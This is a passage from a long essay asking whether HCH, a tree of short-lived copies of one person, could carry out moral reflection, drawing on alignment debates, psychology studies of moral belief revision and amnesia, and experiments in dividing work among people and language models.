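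Yudkowsky had chosen a similar test. He imagined copies who know only arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, and asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a mathematical method for training neural networks. He picked it because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for an engineer to use the method. A teacher can at least explain second derivatives by talking about acceleration.

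Christiano answered in the comments that people can distribute anything they can formalize. In his view, intuition only helps them reach more quickly what they could reach by following the formal rules. To differentiate x² sin x, for example, a copy that has just read the product rule can ask two others for the derivatives of x² and sin x. It then combines their answers, 2x and cos x, into 2x sin x + x² cos x, although none of the copies is fluent in calculus. Copies could divide up a theory in the same way, with one copy responsible for each condition the theory places on the world.

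This is a good answer for applying calculus, but somebody also has to decide what to differentiate. Christiano suggested that a tree can replace a flash of insight with a search, where many copies propose ideas and others check them. Harth tentatively concluded that HCH would not be superintelligent, but he had set brute force aside, so a large enough search could get around his argument.

Chess gives an idea of how large the tree might have to be. If there are thirty legal moves in every position, looking ten moves ahead (counting both players' moves) leads to about 590 trillion positions. A master who can tell at a glance which three moves are worth considering has to look at only 59,049. That ability, which took years to acquire, makes the tree ten billion times smaller.

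Copies that check moral arguments have only Hugh's original sense of what is convincing, whereas the copies at the bottom of a chess search can recognise checkmate. Christiano saw a general danger that a powerful search will find a proposal that fools the people checking it. In ethics, the more arguments the tree tries, the more likely it is to find one that convinces Hugh for bad reasons.

Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break up tasks like Yudkowsky's without merely acting as parts of a computer, and he hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two. Asked about them two years later, he wrote that progress had been much slower than he had hoped, though he still considered it reasonable. The delay is therefore more a reason to doubt his timetable than to doubt that people can learn to do this.

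### The copy that has left the meeting

People often can't predict when a piece of knowledge will be useful. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Steve Byrnes describes the mind as a large collection of models of the world, many of which will react if a new idea contradicts them. Someone reading about an unfamiliar concept in physics doesn't have to search everything they know about physics, because they notice conflicts without looking for them. Byrnes had little confidence in the essay as a whole and has since warned readers not to assume that it still reflects his views, but the experience it describes is familiar.

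In a comment on Harth's series, Byrnes compared this to a meeting. Someone may sit silently through most of it until a colleague suggests an idea, then point out that they tried it last week without success. In a tree of copies, each copy presents a report and leaves, so it is not there when its knowledge turns out to matter.

Suppose Hugh wants to know how much honesty matters at the end of life. One copy considers a dying man who asks his daughter whether his estranged son has forgiven him. The son has not. The copy decides that she may say yes, and reports that the lie comforts her father and hurts nobody. The copy was also influenced by the thought that her father will never find out, but left this out of its report because it seemed too obvious to mention.

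Later, another copy considers a family that promised a dying woman never to sell her house. The copy is inclined to let them sell it, because she will never know. A patient Hugh might stop here, remember having the same thought about the lie, notice that it would excuse breaking almost any promise to the dying, and start to doubt both verdicts. In the tree, the copy that had this thought before has finished its work. The copy considering the house has no particular reason to look for a report about a lie, and even if it found the report, it would read only about comfort and harm.

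As Harth remembered it, an idea that became central to his series started as a footnote. A copy that had written that footnote while answering a smaller question might well have left it out of its answer, and the copy above would never have learned of the idea.

The objection does not apply to anything Hugh knew at the start. If he had once regretted breaking a promise to his grandmother, the copy with the house would probably remember it.

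A tree can also call earlier copies back if messages may contain pointers to them. Hugh could arrange for every copy that has worked on honesty to see each new verdict and say whether it reminds them of anything. The copy that approved the lie would then have a good chance of recognising its own reasoning. With a thousand copies and a thousand verdicts, this takes a million consultations, which is feasible in a tree of a billion copies. But if all 1.1 billion copies in cousin_it's tree commented on one another's work, they would need more than 10^18 consultations, which is not feasible. So somebody still has to guess whose knowledge might be relevant, and a copy judging a house sale might not think to consult one that worked on comforting lies.

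Harth thought pointers and conversations would help with missing context but not with the other problems he had raised. He also told Byrnes not to dismiss divided thinking entirely, since a problem may have a solution nobody has found yet, and Byrnes agreed.

### Asking what to ask

If a copy has time for only a few questions, it can ask for help in choosing them. Christiano relied on this when he expected a sensible adult to ask how to approach a question before trying to answer it. The copy spends a minute asking and gets back the result of perhaps a thousand hours of thought. In the growth model, better questions raise c, which helps far more than a little extra time.

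Harth doubted that the tree could answer these meta-questions. The best next question usually depends on earlier questions and their answers, so finding it requires the same alternation that the copy has no time for. The translation problem also gets worse as the work goes on. At the start, Hugh can ask for the best way to think about honesty. Halfway through, he needs the best way to think about it given everything he has worked out so far, and he has to put all of that into the message.

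Harth supported this with his experience of writing the series. He began by asking what questions are about, which led to a post called "Target systems", and he wrote another early post called "Dependency Graphs". He dropped both, and believed he would never have realised they were the wrong place to start without writing them. When he got stuck, he usually needed a new angle on the problem rather than the answer to a sub-question. He reasoned that if people could always find a useful next question, they would never get stuck.

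This is one person's recollection of one project, and although it shows that Harth needed to alternate, it doesn't show that a single mind had to do all of it. His false starts were already in writing, so a copy given the two abandoned posts and a page on why they had failed might have been able to continue from there. It is hard to tell from introspection whether a page would have been enough, because whoever writes the page already understands what it is supposed to convey.

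Harth gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show people solving something like the hardest exercise in a textbook when they were all new to the material and each had at most thirty minutes. Before writing the series, he would have said 50% to 60%.

Some meta-questions need little context, such as "What did you rely on that seemed too obvious to write down?" People are bad at answering this one, but the copy that approved the daughter's lie might have answered it by reporting that the father will never find out. Another copy could then have compared that report with the one about the house. It would still have had to notice that a reason can seem harmless in one case but be alarming when it appears in both, but Hugh has the judgment to do that in a few minutes.

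## Moral learning and memory

Hugh's judgment took decades to form. Some of it came from arguments and examples that he could repeat to anyone. Some came from practice, as when people who sit with many dying patients learn to sense which of them want to hear the truth. And one or two events, such as the birth of a child, may have changed what he cares about. Every copy starts with the results, but whether the tree can add to them depends on the kind of learning.

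### Changing a principle by judging a case

Explicit inference, in which a person notices that a principle conflicts with a judgment and gives up one of them, suits the tree best. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested whether one conflicting case is enough to prompt such a revision. They asked people online to judge six short stories. For about half of the participants, the last story asked whether to take one person's organs to save five dying patients, which nearly everyone thinks is wrong. For the others, the last story had nothing to do with morality. All participants then used a slider to rate how far they agreed that, in matters of life and death, one should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. About six hours later, they rated the principle again.

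Of the 195 people who began, 67 came back. Those who had read about the organs agreed less with the principle than the others did, by 0.79 standard deviations immediately and by 0.59 six hours later. Horne and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 373 people and could analyse 117 of them after the delay. This time they asked some participants about the principle only in the second session, and these participants also agreed less if they had read about the organs. Among them, a random person from the control group would rate the principle higher than a random reader of the organ story 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Among people who had also rated it in the first session, the figure was 80%, but the groups were too small to show whether the difference between the two figures is real.

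About two thirds of the participants dropped out of each experiment, though their early ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who stayed. Nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so Horne and colleagues inferred the change by comparing groups. Six hours is also a short time for a moral conviction to last, although it is most of the working life of a copy that has only a day.

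A copy can change its mind like this. The change is lost when the copy ends, but the next copy can read the same story in about a minute and will probably react the same way.

The participants who weren't asked about the principle until hours later pose a bigger problem for the tree. Judging a case lowered their agreement with the principle as a side effect, and Horne and colleagues thought it unlikely that they even recalled the story when they rated the principle. A copy of Hugh that gets the question about organs will answer no and finish. By then it may also doubt that we should save the most lives at any cost, but it has no reason to report that doubt, which is lost when the copy ends. Another copy, working on how to share out vaccines, still relies on the principle as much as before. Hugh could ask every copy to list the principles it now trusts less, which would preserve the doubts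 that copies notice.

A patient Hugh doesn't have all his beliefs in mind at once either. Horne and colleagues suggest that people may only ever have "a handful of beliefs" in mind together, which is how contradictions can go unnoticed for years. But when two conflicting beliefs do come to his mind together, the result stays with him whether or not he could say what happened.

### Beliefs that move together

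A person who considers several questions at once can change several beliefs at once. The legal scholar Dan Simon and the psychologist Keith Holyoak showed this in experiments from the late 1990s. Participants first read short, separate passages and rated several points, such as whether an online message board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. Later they acted as judges in a libel case that involved all of these points. A company's share price had collapsed after an investor wrote on a message board that its prospects were poor, and the company was suing the investor.

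People's ratings of the different points were largely unrelated at first, but after the verdict they were consistent with one another. Those who sided with the investor now tended to think that his message was true, that he meant well, that he had not caused the collapse, and that a message board is like a telephone network. The shift had begun before people settled on a verdict.

A copy that saw the whole case would presumably do the same within an hour. But if Hugh gave each point to a different copy, each would return roughly the rating that people gave before the trial, and the ratings would not cohere. The copy that collected them might make the shift itself, though it would know little about the points it was adjusting.

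This need not count against the tree. Reflective equilibrium requires beliefs to adjust to one another, but the participants' beliefs became more coherent without anyone discovering a new connection between them. Whether a message board resembles a telephone network has nothing to do with the investor's motives. Daniels demands independent support in order to rule out this sort of coherence. People who compared rationing by age with rationing by race, by contrast, had discovered a relevant difference.

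A mind that adjusts its beliefs to fit one another does not reliably distinguish these cases. The tree has an advantage here because Hugh can have some copies rate each point alone and others rate it after reading everything. Where the ratings differ, another copy can ask what in the rest of the case justifies the difference. One person cannot run this check on himself, because he cannot undo having read the case.

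### Training a feeling

The philosopher Peter Railton argues that moral feelings are learned. On his account, people's emotions constantly register how they expect a situation to turn out, and those emotions adjust when it turns out differently. A nurse who has told many families bad news will have misjudged some of them. Over the years, the nurse learns from those mistakes to notice a hesitation that a newcomer would miss, and to feel uneasy at the right moment, often without being able to say why.

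This kind of learning gets some feedback, unlike a bet on whether eating pigs is permissible. People can observe that a lie humiliated someone, even though they can't observe that it was wrong. A copy in a room with a computer rarely gets even that feedback. The copy that let the daughter lie to her dying father, for example, never sees how he reacts.

Even with good feedback, the learning is slow. In a simple model that psychologists often use, each case moves a feeling a fixed fraction of the way towards what the case suggests:

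F_new = F + a(x − F).

Here F is how bad a comforting lie feels to Hugh, x is how bad it would feel if he fully took in what such lies do, and a is the speed of learning. If a is 0.05, five cases close 23% of the gap between F and x, and fifty cases close 92%. If Hugh divides the fifty cases among ten copies, each copy closes 23% of the gap and its successor starts from the beginning. Averaging their verdicts doesn't help, because all ten stop at the same point.

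A copy higher up could notice that all ten moved in the same direction, estimate how far Hugh would have gone, and correct its verdicts to match. This might work well enough for one feeling about one kind of act, but it doesn't work for attention, because a copy cannot correct for a hesitation it has not noticed.

The other option is to give all fifty cases to one copy. At ten minutes each, reading them would take a little over eight hours, so a copy with a day would have some time left to use what it had learned. The next copy would have to read them all again. A written case also contains only what its author noticed, so the translation problem is worst when the skill is itself a matter of noticing.

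### Experiences that change the judge

Other experiences change what a person cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael DePaul's idea of a moral conversion, in which someone is convinced by the worldview of a thinker like Marx or Nietzsche and adopts beliefs that break with their old ones. DePaul defends a radical version of reflective equilibrium that allows for this. He also thinks that making one's beliefs coherent is worth little if one's moral sense is naive or warped, so people should seek experiences that might mature it, including those that novels and plays offer.

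A copy with a few days can read a long novel, or Nietzsche. If the book changes its moral views, it has to explain the change to a copy that has not read the book. Elgin holds that people's initial commitments deserve a presumption in their favour, which good reasons can override. The tree favours Hugh's initial commitments more strongly than this, since every copy begins with them at full strength, however many earlier copies have abandoned them.

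DePaul would consider this a defect, but it also protects Hugh. A book can corrupt a reader as well as enlighten one, and a fresh copy is well placed to notice that the last one has begun to sound like a fanatic. But the fresh copy may also mistake an insight for fanaticism. Hugh can reduce that risk by passing on the book along with the conclusion and letting several copies read it.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it. Tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, is an example, because no description can teach someone its taste. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what matters to people, and becoming a parent can be transformative in both ways.

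A copy that lasts only a few days cannot raise a child, and if Paul is right, a childless Hugh cannot learn from messages what raising one would teach him. Copies can collect parents' accounts of how their priorities changed, and Hugh can give this testimony some weight. He would then be like someone who has never tasted durian but believes on good authority that it is delicious.

Whether Hugh should defer to the father he might become is a separate question. The childless Hugh may think that everyone's children matter equally, while the father may care far more about his own. The father knows something that the childless Hugh doesn't, but he also has a new stake in the answer. Paul's work raises the question of whether the preferences from before or after the experience should decide such a case. A tree built from the childless Hugh could reach one of his possible equilibria, but not the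 one that depends on having had the child, unless a report can convey everything the experience adds.

### What amnesic patients carry with them

People with severe amnesia live more like copies than anyone else does. Damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form new memories of events, can leave people able to reason and talk normally but unable to recall what they did an hour ago. *Memory as Social Glue* describes K.C., who injured his head in a motorcycle accident in 1981. His intelligence and language remained intact, and he still knew most of the facts he had learned before the accident, much as a copy of Hugh keeps Hugh's knowledge.

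But K.C. also lost the ability to relive events from any part of his life. Copies have that ability, and it may matter for moral judgment. According to *Morality across time*, Berntsen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the memories people retrieved in response to cue words had moral content, such as finding a wallet on a bus and returning it. The share rose to more than half when people were prompted for memories of greater personal relevance. A copy can draw on a lifetime of such memories, though it cannot add to them.

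Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, tested whether people can change their attitudes because of something they no longer remember. Earlier experiments had suggested that after a difficult choice, people like what they chose more and what they rejected less. Twelve amnesic patients and twelve people of similar age ranked fifteen art prints. Each then chose a pair to hang at home, either the prints they had ranked 4th and 10th or those they had ranked 6th and 12th. After a distracting task, everyone ranked the prints again.

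The chosen prints had gained 2.3 places on the rejected ones among the patients and 2.0 among the healthy participants. Lieberman and colleagues then tested both groups' memory. Of the prints they correctly recognised as part of the choice, the healthy participants sorted 91% correctly into chosen and rejected. The patients sorted 44% correctly, no better than guessing.

Lieberman and colleagues acknowledged that the patients might have changed their attitudes when they chose, before they forgot. In either case, the patients seemed to have kept something they could not have written down. If moral attitudes work the same way, a copy can lose learning it does not know it has.

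Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, dispute the result because of a statistical problem that nobody had pointed out in 2001. Someone who gives Lisbon and Rome six points each as holiday destinations but slightly prefers Lisbon will probably choose Lisbon, and will probably rate it higher next time, even if choosing didn't change the preference. Lieberman and colleagues' comparison set of prints could not reveal this problem because the participants made no choices among them.

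Chammat and colleagues therefore compared two orders. In one, people rated destinations, chose between them, and rated them again. In the other, they gave both ratings before choosing. The choice itself affected the ratings only when people remembered what they had chosen and rejected. This was true of both healthy people and twelve patients with mild cognitive impairment. These patients had a milder condition than those in the earlier study, so the two experiments are not quite comparable. Still, the statistical objection is strong enough that Lieberman and colleagues' result is weak evidence.

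If Chammat and colleagues are right, the tree's prospects improve, because a note might replace the memory. They mention an experiment in which Johansson and colleagues misled people about which of two faces they had chosen, and the participants came to prefer the face they believed they had chosen. Chammat and colleagues suspect that this effect, too, depends on remembering the false choice. So a copy that reads that Hugh put honesty above comfort last week may move towards honesty, even if the note is wrong, unless it regards this as some other copy's decision.

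Patients may carry over moods as well. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) notes that negative emotions linger longer in people with hippocampal damage than in others. But if a copy spends the morning reading about torture, the next copy still starts in the same cheerful mood Hugh was in at the start. So a change in a patient's attitudes without memory doesn't show that a copy's attitudes would change, because the patient still has the same brain and the next copy does not.

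### Moral dilemmas without new memories

McCormick and colleagues gave fifty scenarios to five men with hippocampal damage and eleven healthy men. Thirteen involved a terrible act that would serve a greater good. In one, a submarine is running out of oxygen, and the captain can save the crew only by shooting a sailor who is already dying. The patients said they would carry out such acts 34% of the time and the healthy men 65%.

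The two groups hardly differed on the other kinds of scenario. On less personal dilemmas, such as whether to keep the cash from a lost wallet, they said yes 55% and 60% of the time. Almost nobody in either group would leave an injured man by the roadside to keep blood off their car's leather seats.

The participants' explanations are more directly relevant to the tree. The healthy men typically worked out a theory during the experiment, which is something like reflective equilibrium. They might decide that killing is excusable if the victim is a fatally wounded soldier, or if the person deciding is an elected leader responsible for others. The patients reported no such strategies and judged each case by what felt right, as separate copies might if they received no notes.

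However, the patients also had trouble imagining scenes. McCormick and colleagues think the patients answered differently because they could not picture the lives they would save, and so could not get past their horror at the killing. The experiment cannot show whether this or the lack of a theory explains their answers. Only the lack of a theory would apply to the tree, because copies of Hugh can picture scenes as well as he can.

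However, Craver and Keven (2016), in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*, found no such reluctance to sacrifice one person for others. McCormick and colleagues suggested that some of Craver and Keven's patients may have had damage to the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. They also pointed out that Craver and Keven had asked what is morally acceptable, which may be less upsetting than "what would you do".

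Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021), in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, found that framing the question personally made no difference to patients or controls. Their patients were again less willing than healthy people to accept harm for a greater good, except for one whose damage extended into the amygdala on both sides. This exception fits the suggestion about the amygdala, but one patient is very little evidence.

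These studies collected patients' verdicts but did not follow their moral outlook over the years, which would be a closer test of what happens when someone keeps making moral judgments without remembering them. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, lists as open the related question of whether patients with hippocampal damage order their values inconsistently or very rigidly. Inconsistency would suggest that people need new memories to keep their values in order, while rigidity would suggest that their values last without new memories but stop developing, as one would more expect of a tree whose copies all start from the same Hugh.

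### When the starting person knows enough

Defenders of the tree can reply that Hugh's moral sense is already mature and all the copies inherit it, so the tree only has to apply it. The amnesia studies give this reply some support. The review describes patients with hippocampal damage as having high moral standards, and although McCormick and colleagues' patients had trouble forming new memories, they answered most kinds of scenario much as healthy people did.

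The reply works for questions where Hugh knows what matters and has to find out what is true. For example, finding out whether a pension rule leaves widows worse off than widowers takes a lot of work but no new moral sensitivity. The reply also works where Hugh already has the relevant judgments but has never compared them, such as his judgments about rationing by age and rationing by race. A copy that sees both can compare them, and its successor can follow the comparison by reading a paragraph about it.

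It is less convincing where the answer depends on discernment Hugh never acquired. Suppose his mother once asked never to be put in a nursing home, and she now has dementia and lives in one, apparently content. Hugh has to decide which of her wishes to honour. His copies can read everything philosophers have written about this and compare hundreds of cases. But if he has never cared for anyone with dementia, none of them will know how to tell contentment from resignation in someone who can no longer explain herself, so the tree could give him only a well-read beginner's opinion.

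The reply fails if Hugh's moral sense itself needs to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines someone with far-right commitments who feels some pull towards equality but has little confidence in it. Rawls's rule about discarding such judgments would remove the pull at the start, and critics of the rule object that reflection might have found principled support for the pull. The tree can look for that support, perhaps more thoroughly than that person would. But in an ordinary life the pull might also grow stronger, perhaps over years of working beside people they used to look down on. In the tree, every copy feels the pull as faintly as the last one did, and this affects how it judges the arguments for equality.

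Hugh can do some of the learning before anyone copies him. If he expects to ask about dementia, he can spend a year working in a nursing home, and every copy will then start with that experience. But he has to know in advance which experience he will need.

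## Experiments on dividing big-picture work into small pieces

Nobody can copy Hugh, but researchers have tested parts of HCH with programmers, crowd workers and language models. They mostly chose tasks with a known right answer so that they could score the results. Moral questions have no known right answers, so these experiments are most useful for showing where and why divided work fails.

### Ten minutes per programmer

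*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a relay that Ought ran in the autumn of 2018. The 103 volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems take some mathematical insight and a working program. Each player had ten minutes. The first player got the problem, and each later player also got a shared document of notes and the code so far. A chain of players ended when one of them computed the right answer, which the website can confirm.

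The players started 40 problems and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, but they did not run a rigorous comparison. Many of the chains were also too short to be a fair test. The players worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, but 15 of the 40 chains had at most five players and so at most 50 minutes, in which some solo programmers would also have failed.

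The longest chain's failure is harder to excuse. Forty-one players spent nearly seven hours on one problem and did not solve it, probably because no one fixed a mistake in a single line of code. Every player could have read that line, but ten minutes was too short to understand the program well enough to see the mistake.

One player wrote in the comments that handovers went well when the previous player had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In other cases the player opened ten pages of notes and spent all ten minutes reading them. Players began to label their notes so that successors would know what to skip, and some spent their whole turn tidying up. These habits might have helped with more practice, but most of the volunteers worked on only a few problems.

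Fuller notes are not always better. Goldhaber and Evans mention an experiment in which each person could pass on only limited information about how to use a tool to the next. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon. A copy of Hugh that inherits a confident moral theory might likewise stop looking for cases that don't fit it.

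### Clues that make sense only together

In *Dropping the Baton?*, Li, Manns and colleagues (2019) studied people who, unlike the relay players, mostly could not read the whole problem. They hired 325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to find the target of a fictional terrorist attack. The evidence was in fifteen reports, most of them about 400 words long. Ten were relevant and five were decoys.

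The workers formed a pipeline. One group picked out the relevant reports, the next extracted facts from them, and a third sorted the facts by possible target. A fourth chose the most likely target, and a fifth wrote up the case. Depending on the version, a worker in the first four groups saw one item at a time, three items, or everything the previous group had produced.

The target was the New York Stock Exchange, and the groups didn't find it in any version where they relied on one another's work. Workers who each saw only one report kept just seven of the ten relevant reports between them and rejected the one about the exchange. They also rejected two reports that used the terrorists' aliases, because only another report revealed whose aliases they were. This is an example of Fodor's isotropy, since workers couldn't tell from a report about a stranger alone that it mattered.

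Workers who saw three reports each kept nine of the ten relevant ones, and workers who saw all fifteen kept all ten, along with four decoys. But seeing the whole set made it harder to extract facts. Workers who extracted from the whole set ignored five relevant reports and found seven facts, compared with sixteen from the workers who took one report each. None of them extracted the fact about the exchange.

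Li and colleagues concluded that the right amount of context depends on the step. Extracting facts worked best with a little text at a time, and choosing between possible targets benefited most from seeing all of them together. A tree could follow the same pattern, with narrow views at the bottom and the widest view at the top. But the top copy still couldn't consider anything the copies below had discarded, just as the fourth group couldn't consider the exchange because it was no longer on the list when they compared targets.

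Some later workers caught earlier mistakes, but most took what they received as correct. Experts usually go back to the source. The pipeline gave workers no way to ask for the reports again, though copies in HCH could do this. When Li and colleagues gave each group correct input, the final write-up connected all six key facts, but when the groups worked from one another's output, it contained only one.

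Part of the failure came from workers' low effort rather than from dividing the work. The pay was $7.25 an hour, some workers typed "good" where they should have explained their reasoning, and three final stories were copies of news reports about a real bombing. Hugh's copies would presumably try harder. Li and colleagues also didn't give one person the whole case and plenty of time for comparison, although earlier work had suggested that the mystery is difficult even for a committed analyst.

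### Judging an argument without reading the text

Ought studied a related problem in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), where judges saw pieces of an argument about a text they had not read. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert backed the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with short quotations. Another expert added quotations that pointed the other way. Each judge saw a single step, with at most 400 characters of argument and 200 of rebuttal, and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

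Of the 49 claims that Ought analysed, this procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true ones and 1 of the 25 false ones. Its accuracy was therefore 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. With quotations but no subclaims, accuracy was 65%. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance.

The result is fragile, because Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data, and two other reasonable choices gave 59% and 55%. Ought also had no ordinary judge read the whole review, which is about a page long and would have settled most of the claims in a few minutes. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, later commented on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that the results did not seem very conclusive and the promised further experiments did not seem to have appeared.

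The mistakes are more informative than the percentages. One false claim was that a film is about a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which makes them sound like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties. The review makes this clear only through remarks scattered across the page, so no 200-character quotation could have corrected the impression.

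In another review, Ebert conveyed that a film is good with a paragraph about what its heroine goes through, though no single sentence in it praises the film. An old racist insults her at work, a truck blows smoke at her in traffic, and a stranger in a bar spoils the ending of her book. With one choice of cut-offs, Ought wrongly rejected twelve true claims, and for six of them the evidence was ambiguous or indirect in this way. Moral considerations are often like this too. Fifty small things, none of which would be worth reporting on its own, may persuade someone that a nursing home is treating its residents badly.

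Judges also had trouble noticing missing evidence. In eight of the nine false claims that Ought accepted with the same cut-offs, they overlooked that part of the claim had no support. Critics could not point this out because Ought let them use only quotations, and they had no passage to quote that would show the gap. An easy fix is to let critics write their own objections. Ought expected larger trees to help with indirect evidence, but its arguments never had more than two levels.

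### Articles that nobody planned

Crowd workers have done better at writing. *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016) describes the Knowledge Accelerator, which Nathan Hahn and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University. Workers on Mechanical Turk researched questions such as how to unclog a bathroom drain, each handling only a small segment. A machine-learning program grouped their findings, gave out new assignments and structured the article, so no person had to keep the whole project in mind.

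The system wrote articles on eleven questions for about $100 each. On all but two questions, paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher than competing web pages, including the top five Google results. According to Campus Technology's *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing* (2016), both exceptions were about travel, where websites put a lot of effort into collecting good advice.

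Existing web pages are a weak comparison, since nobody wrote them for these reviewers or on this budget. CrowdForge, an earlier system from the same university, had a better comparison. Its researchers paid eight people $3.05 each to work alone, writing short articles on the same subjects as the group. Fifteen readers preferred the group's articles and rated them about as highly as a Wikipedia entry. However, Feldman and McInnis (2020) note in *How We Write with Crowds* that while some systems have matched a solo writer, this has been hard to achieve.

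A guide to blocked drains can be good even if its sections have little to do with one another. If one section recommends baking soda and another calls it useless, the guide can still help because the reader can try a plunger. But reflection on moral beliefs is supposed to remove such contradictions. Sorting findings by topic would not be enough to find them, because the conflicting beliefs may belong to different topics.

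### Wentworth's case against dividing problems

Wentworth argued in 2022 that anyone who has worked in a company could have predicted the relay's failure, though he called his post an uharitable rant that conveyed his intuitions rather than his considered view. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. Its defenders reply that copies of one person would not have the office politics of real bureaucracies. But most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, and Wentworth thinks their organisations work badly anyway because coordination and good interfaces between people are scarce.

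One relay player reportedly said that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually somebody would ignore them and solve the whole problem in one turn. The published examples are more mixed. On one problem Goldhaber and Evans describe, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer.

Wentworth's other main example is a business owner who needs a contract and hires a lawyer. The owner knows what the business needs, the lawyer knows the law, and together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who had studied law would write alone. This example favors HCH more than Wentworth intended, since a copy of Hugh that reads up on contract law still knows what Hugh wanted at the start. But if another copy has since come to care less about some clause, the first copy doesn't know that, just as the lawyer doesn't know what the business needs.

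Wei Dai objected that economists trace most of the waste in organisations to people having different interests, whereas copies would share the same ones. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about twenty people where everybody wanted roughly the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house early in the pandemic, where the housemates spent hours every week negotiating who could do what. They eventually agreed that each would do as they pleased and pay the house a dollar for every microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The price helped even though they trusted one another completely, because nobody knew how much a walk with a friend was worth to somebody else.

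Copies of Hugh would know this about each other at first. After a day on different questions, they would still have the same goals but would have learned different things. Dai's point therefore removes only part of the problem, because the copies would still differ in what they know, and that is the part that matters for revising beliefs together.

Shah had a different reason for hope. Working out good rules for cooperation takes the same effort whether a thousand copies or a billion will follow them, while an ordinary company has to train every new employee. Wentworth accepted this and said testing it on people should be a high priority. Shah had also predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played, guessing that one hard problem would take more than 1,500 players. He wrote afterwards that he would have been considerably more optimistic with thirty minutes per player.

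Wentworth's most worrying argument for Hugh is that the more persuasive a message is, the further it travels up the tree, whether or not it is true. Suppose a copy far down the tree ignores its question and replies that the copy at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is gripping enough, the copy above passes it on, and so does the next. A larger tree produces more such messages. None of this requires any copy to have bad intentions. One commenter suggested that copies who could run experiments would be less vulnerable, and Wentworth agreed that he would be much more optimistic about them. But few experiments could expose a gripping mistake about a moral question.

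Several people pointed out that large companies get a great deal done. Wentworth did not deny that some problems divide well, but he was asking whether a whole project can avoid every problem that doesn't, because one is enough to spoil it. Similarly, in Hugh's reflection, a tree might handle ninety-nine of a hundred revisions perfectly and still reach the wrong outlook because the hundredth required a comparison that no copy could make.

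### Language models that call themselves

Language models suit these experiments better than people do because researchers can start any number of identical copies with clean memories. The early results were modest. In a test of factored cognition described on EleutherAI's blog, a model made more mistakes on more deeply nested problems, since a single wrong step can make the final answer wrong.

In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books with a tree. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People who had read the books rated about 5% of the results as good as a human's summary. Many of the others read like lists of events. The model at the top had the right facts but failed to identify what the book was about, much as Ought's judges could not tell from quotations that a paragraph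 was praise.

In *BooookScore* (2023), Yapei Chang and colleagues used stronger models and recently published books to compare merging summaries in a tree with updating a single summary from chapter to chapter. Merging gave more coherent summaries, while the running summary contained more detail, which some readers preferred. The researchers called a summary coherent if few of its sentences would confuse a reader, for example by mentioning a character it never introduced. This is a much weaker standard than the coherence philosophers require of a set of moral beliefs.

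By 2025, models could complete very long tasks in tiny steps. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system gave each fresh call to the model only the strategy and the current position, and it kept sampling answers for each move until one was three votes ahead. It made no mistakes. Without voting, a model that erred once in a thousand moves would have made about a thousand. But the task was well suited to a relay, because the researchers supplied the strategy and any position of the discs can be described in a line or two. The experiment confirms that unreliable copies need not ruin a long computation, but it doesn't show that they can find a strategy.

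Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single AI agents with teams of agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). On financial analysis, which can be split into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task where each step changes which steps are possible next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. Revising a set of beliefs resembles the planning task, because giving up one belief changes which others are worth keeping.

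*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes the system closest to HCH. The top-level model receives the length of a long text, a short extract and a pointer to the rest, rather than the full text. It then writes programs that split the text into pieces and call other models on any number of them. These can be ordinary models or, if the system allows more levels, models that make calls of their own. The programs store the results in variables, and the top-level model receives only a shortened printout.

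Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 at the top and the smaller GPT-5-mini below. The table gives scores out of 100 on four kinds of task: answering questions about a codebase, answering questions whose evidence is spread over a thousand documents, drawing a conclusion that depends on nearly every entry in a long list, and finding all pairs of entries in a list that meet some condition.

| Set-up | Code | Documents | List | Pairs |
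|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads everything | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with running summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
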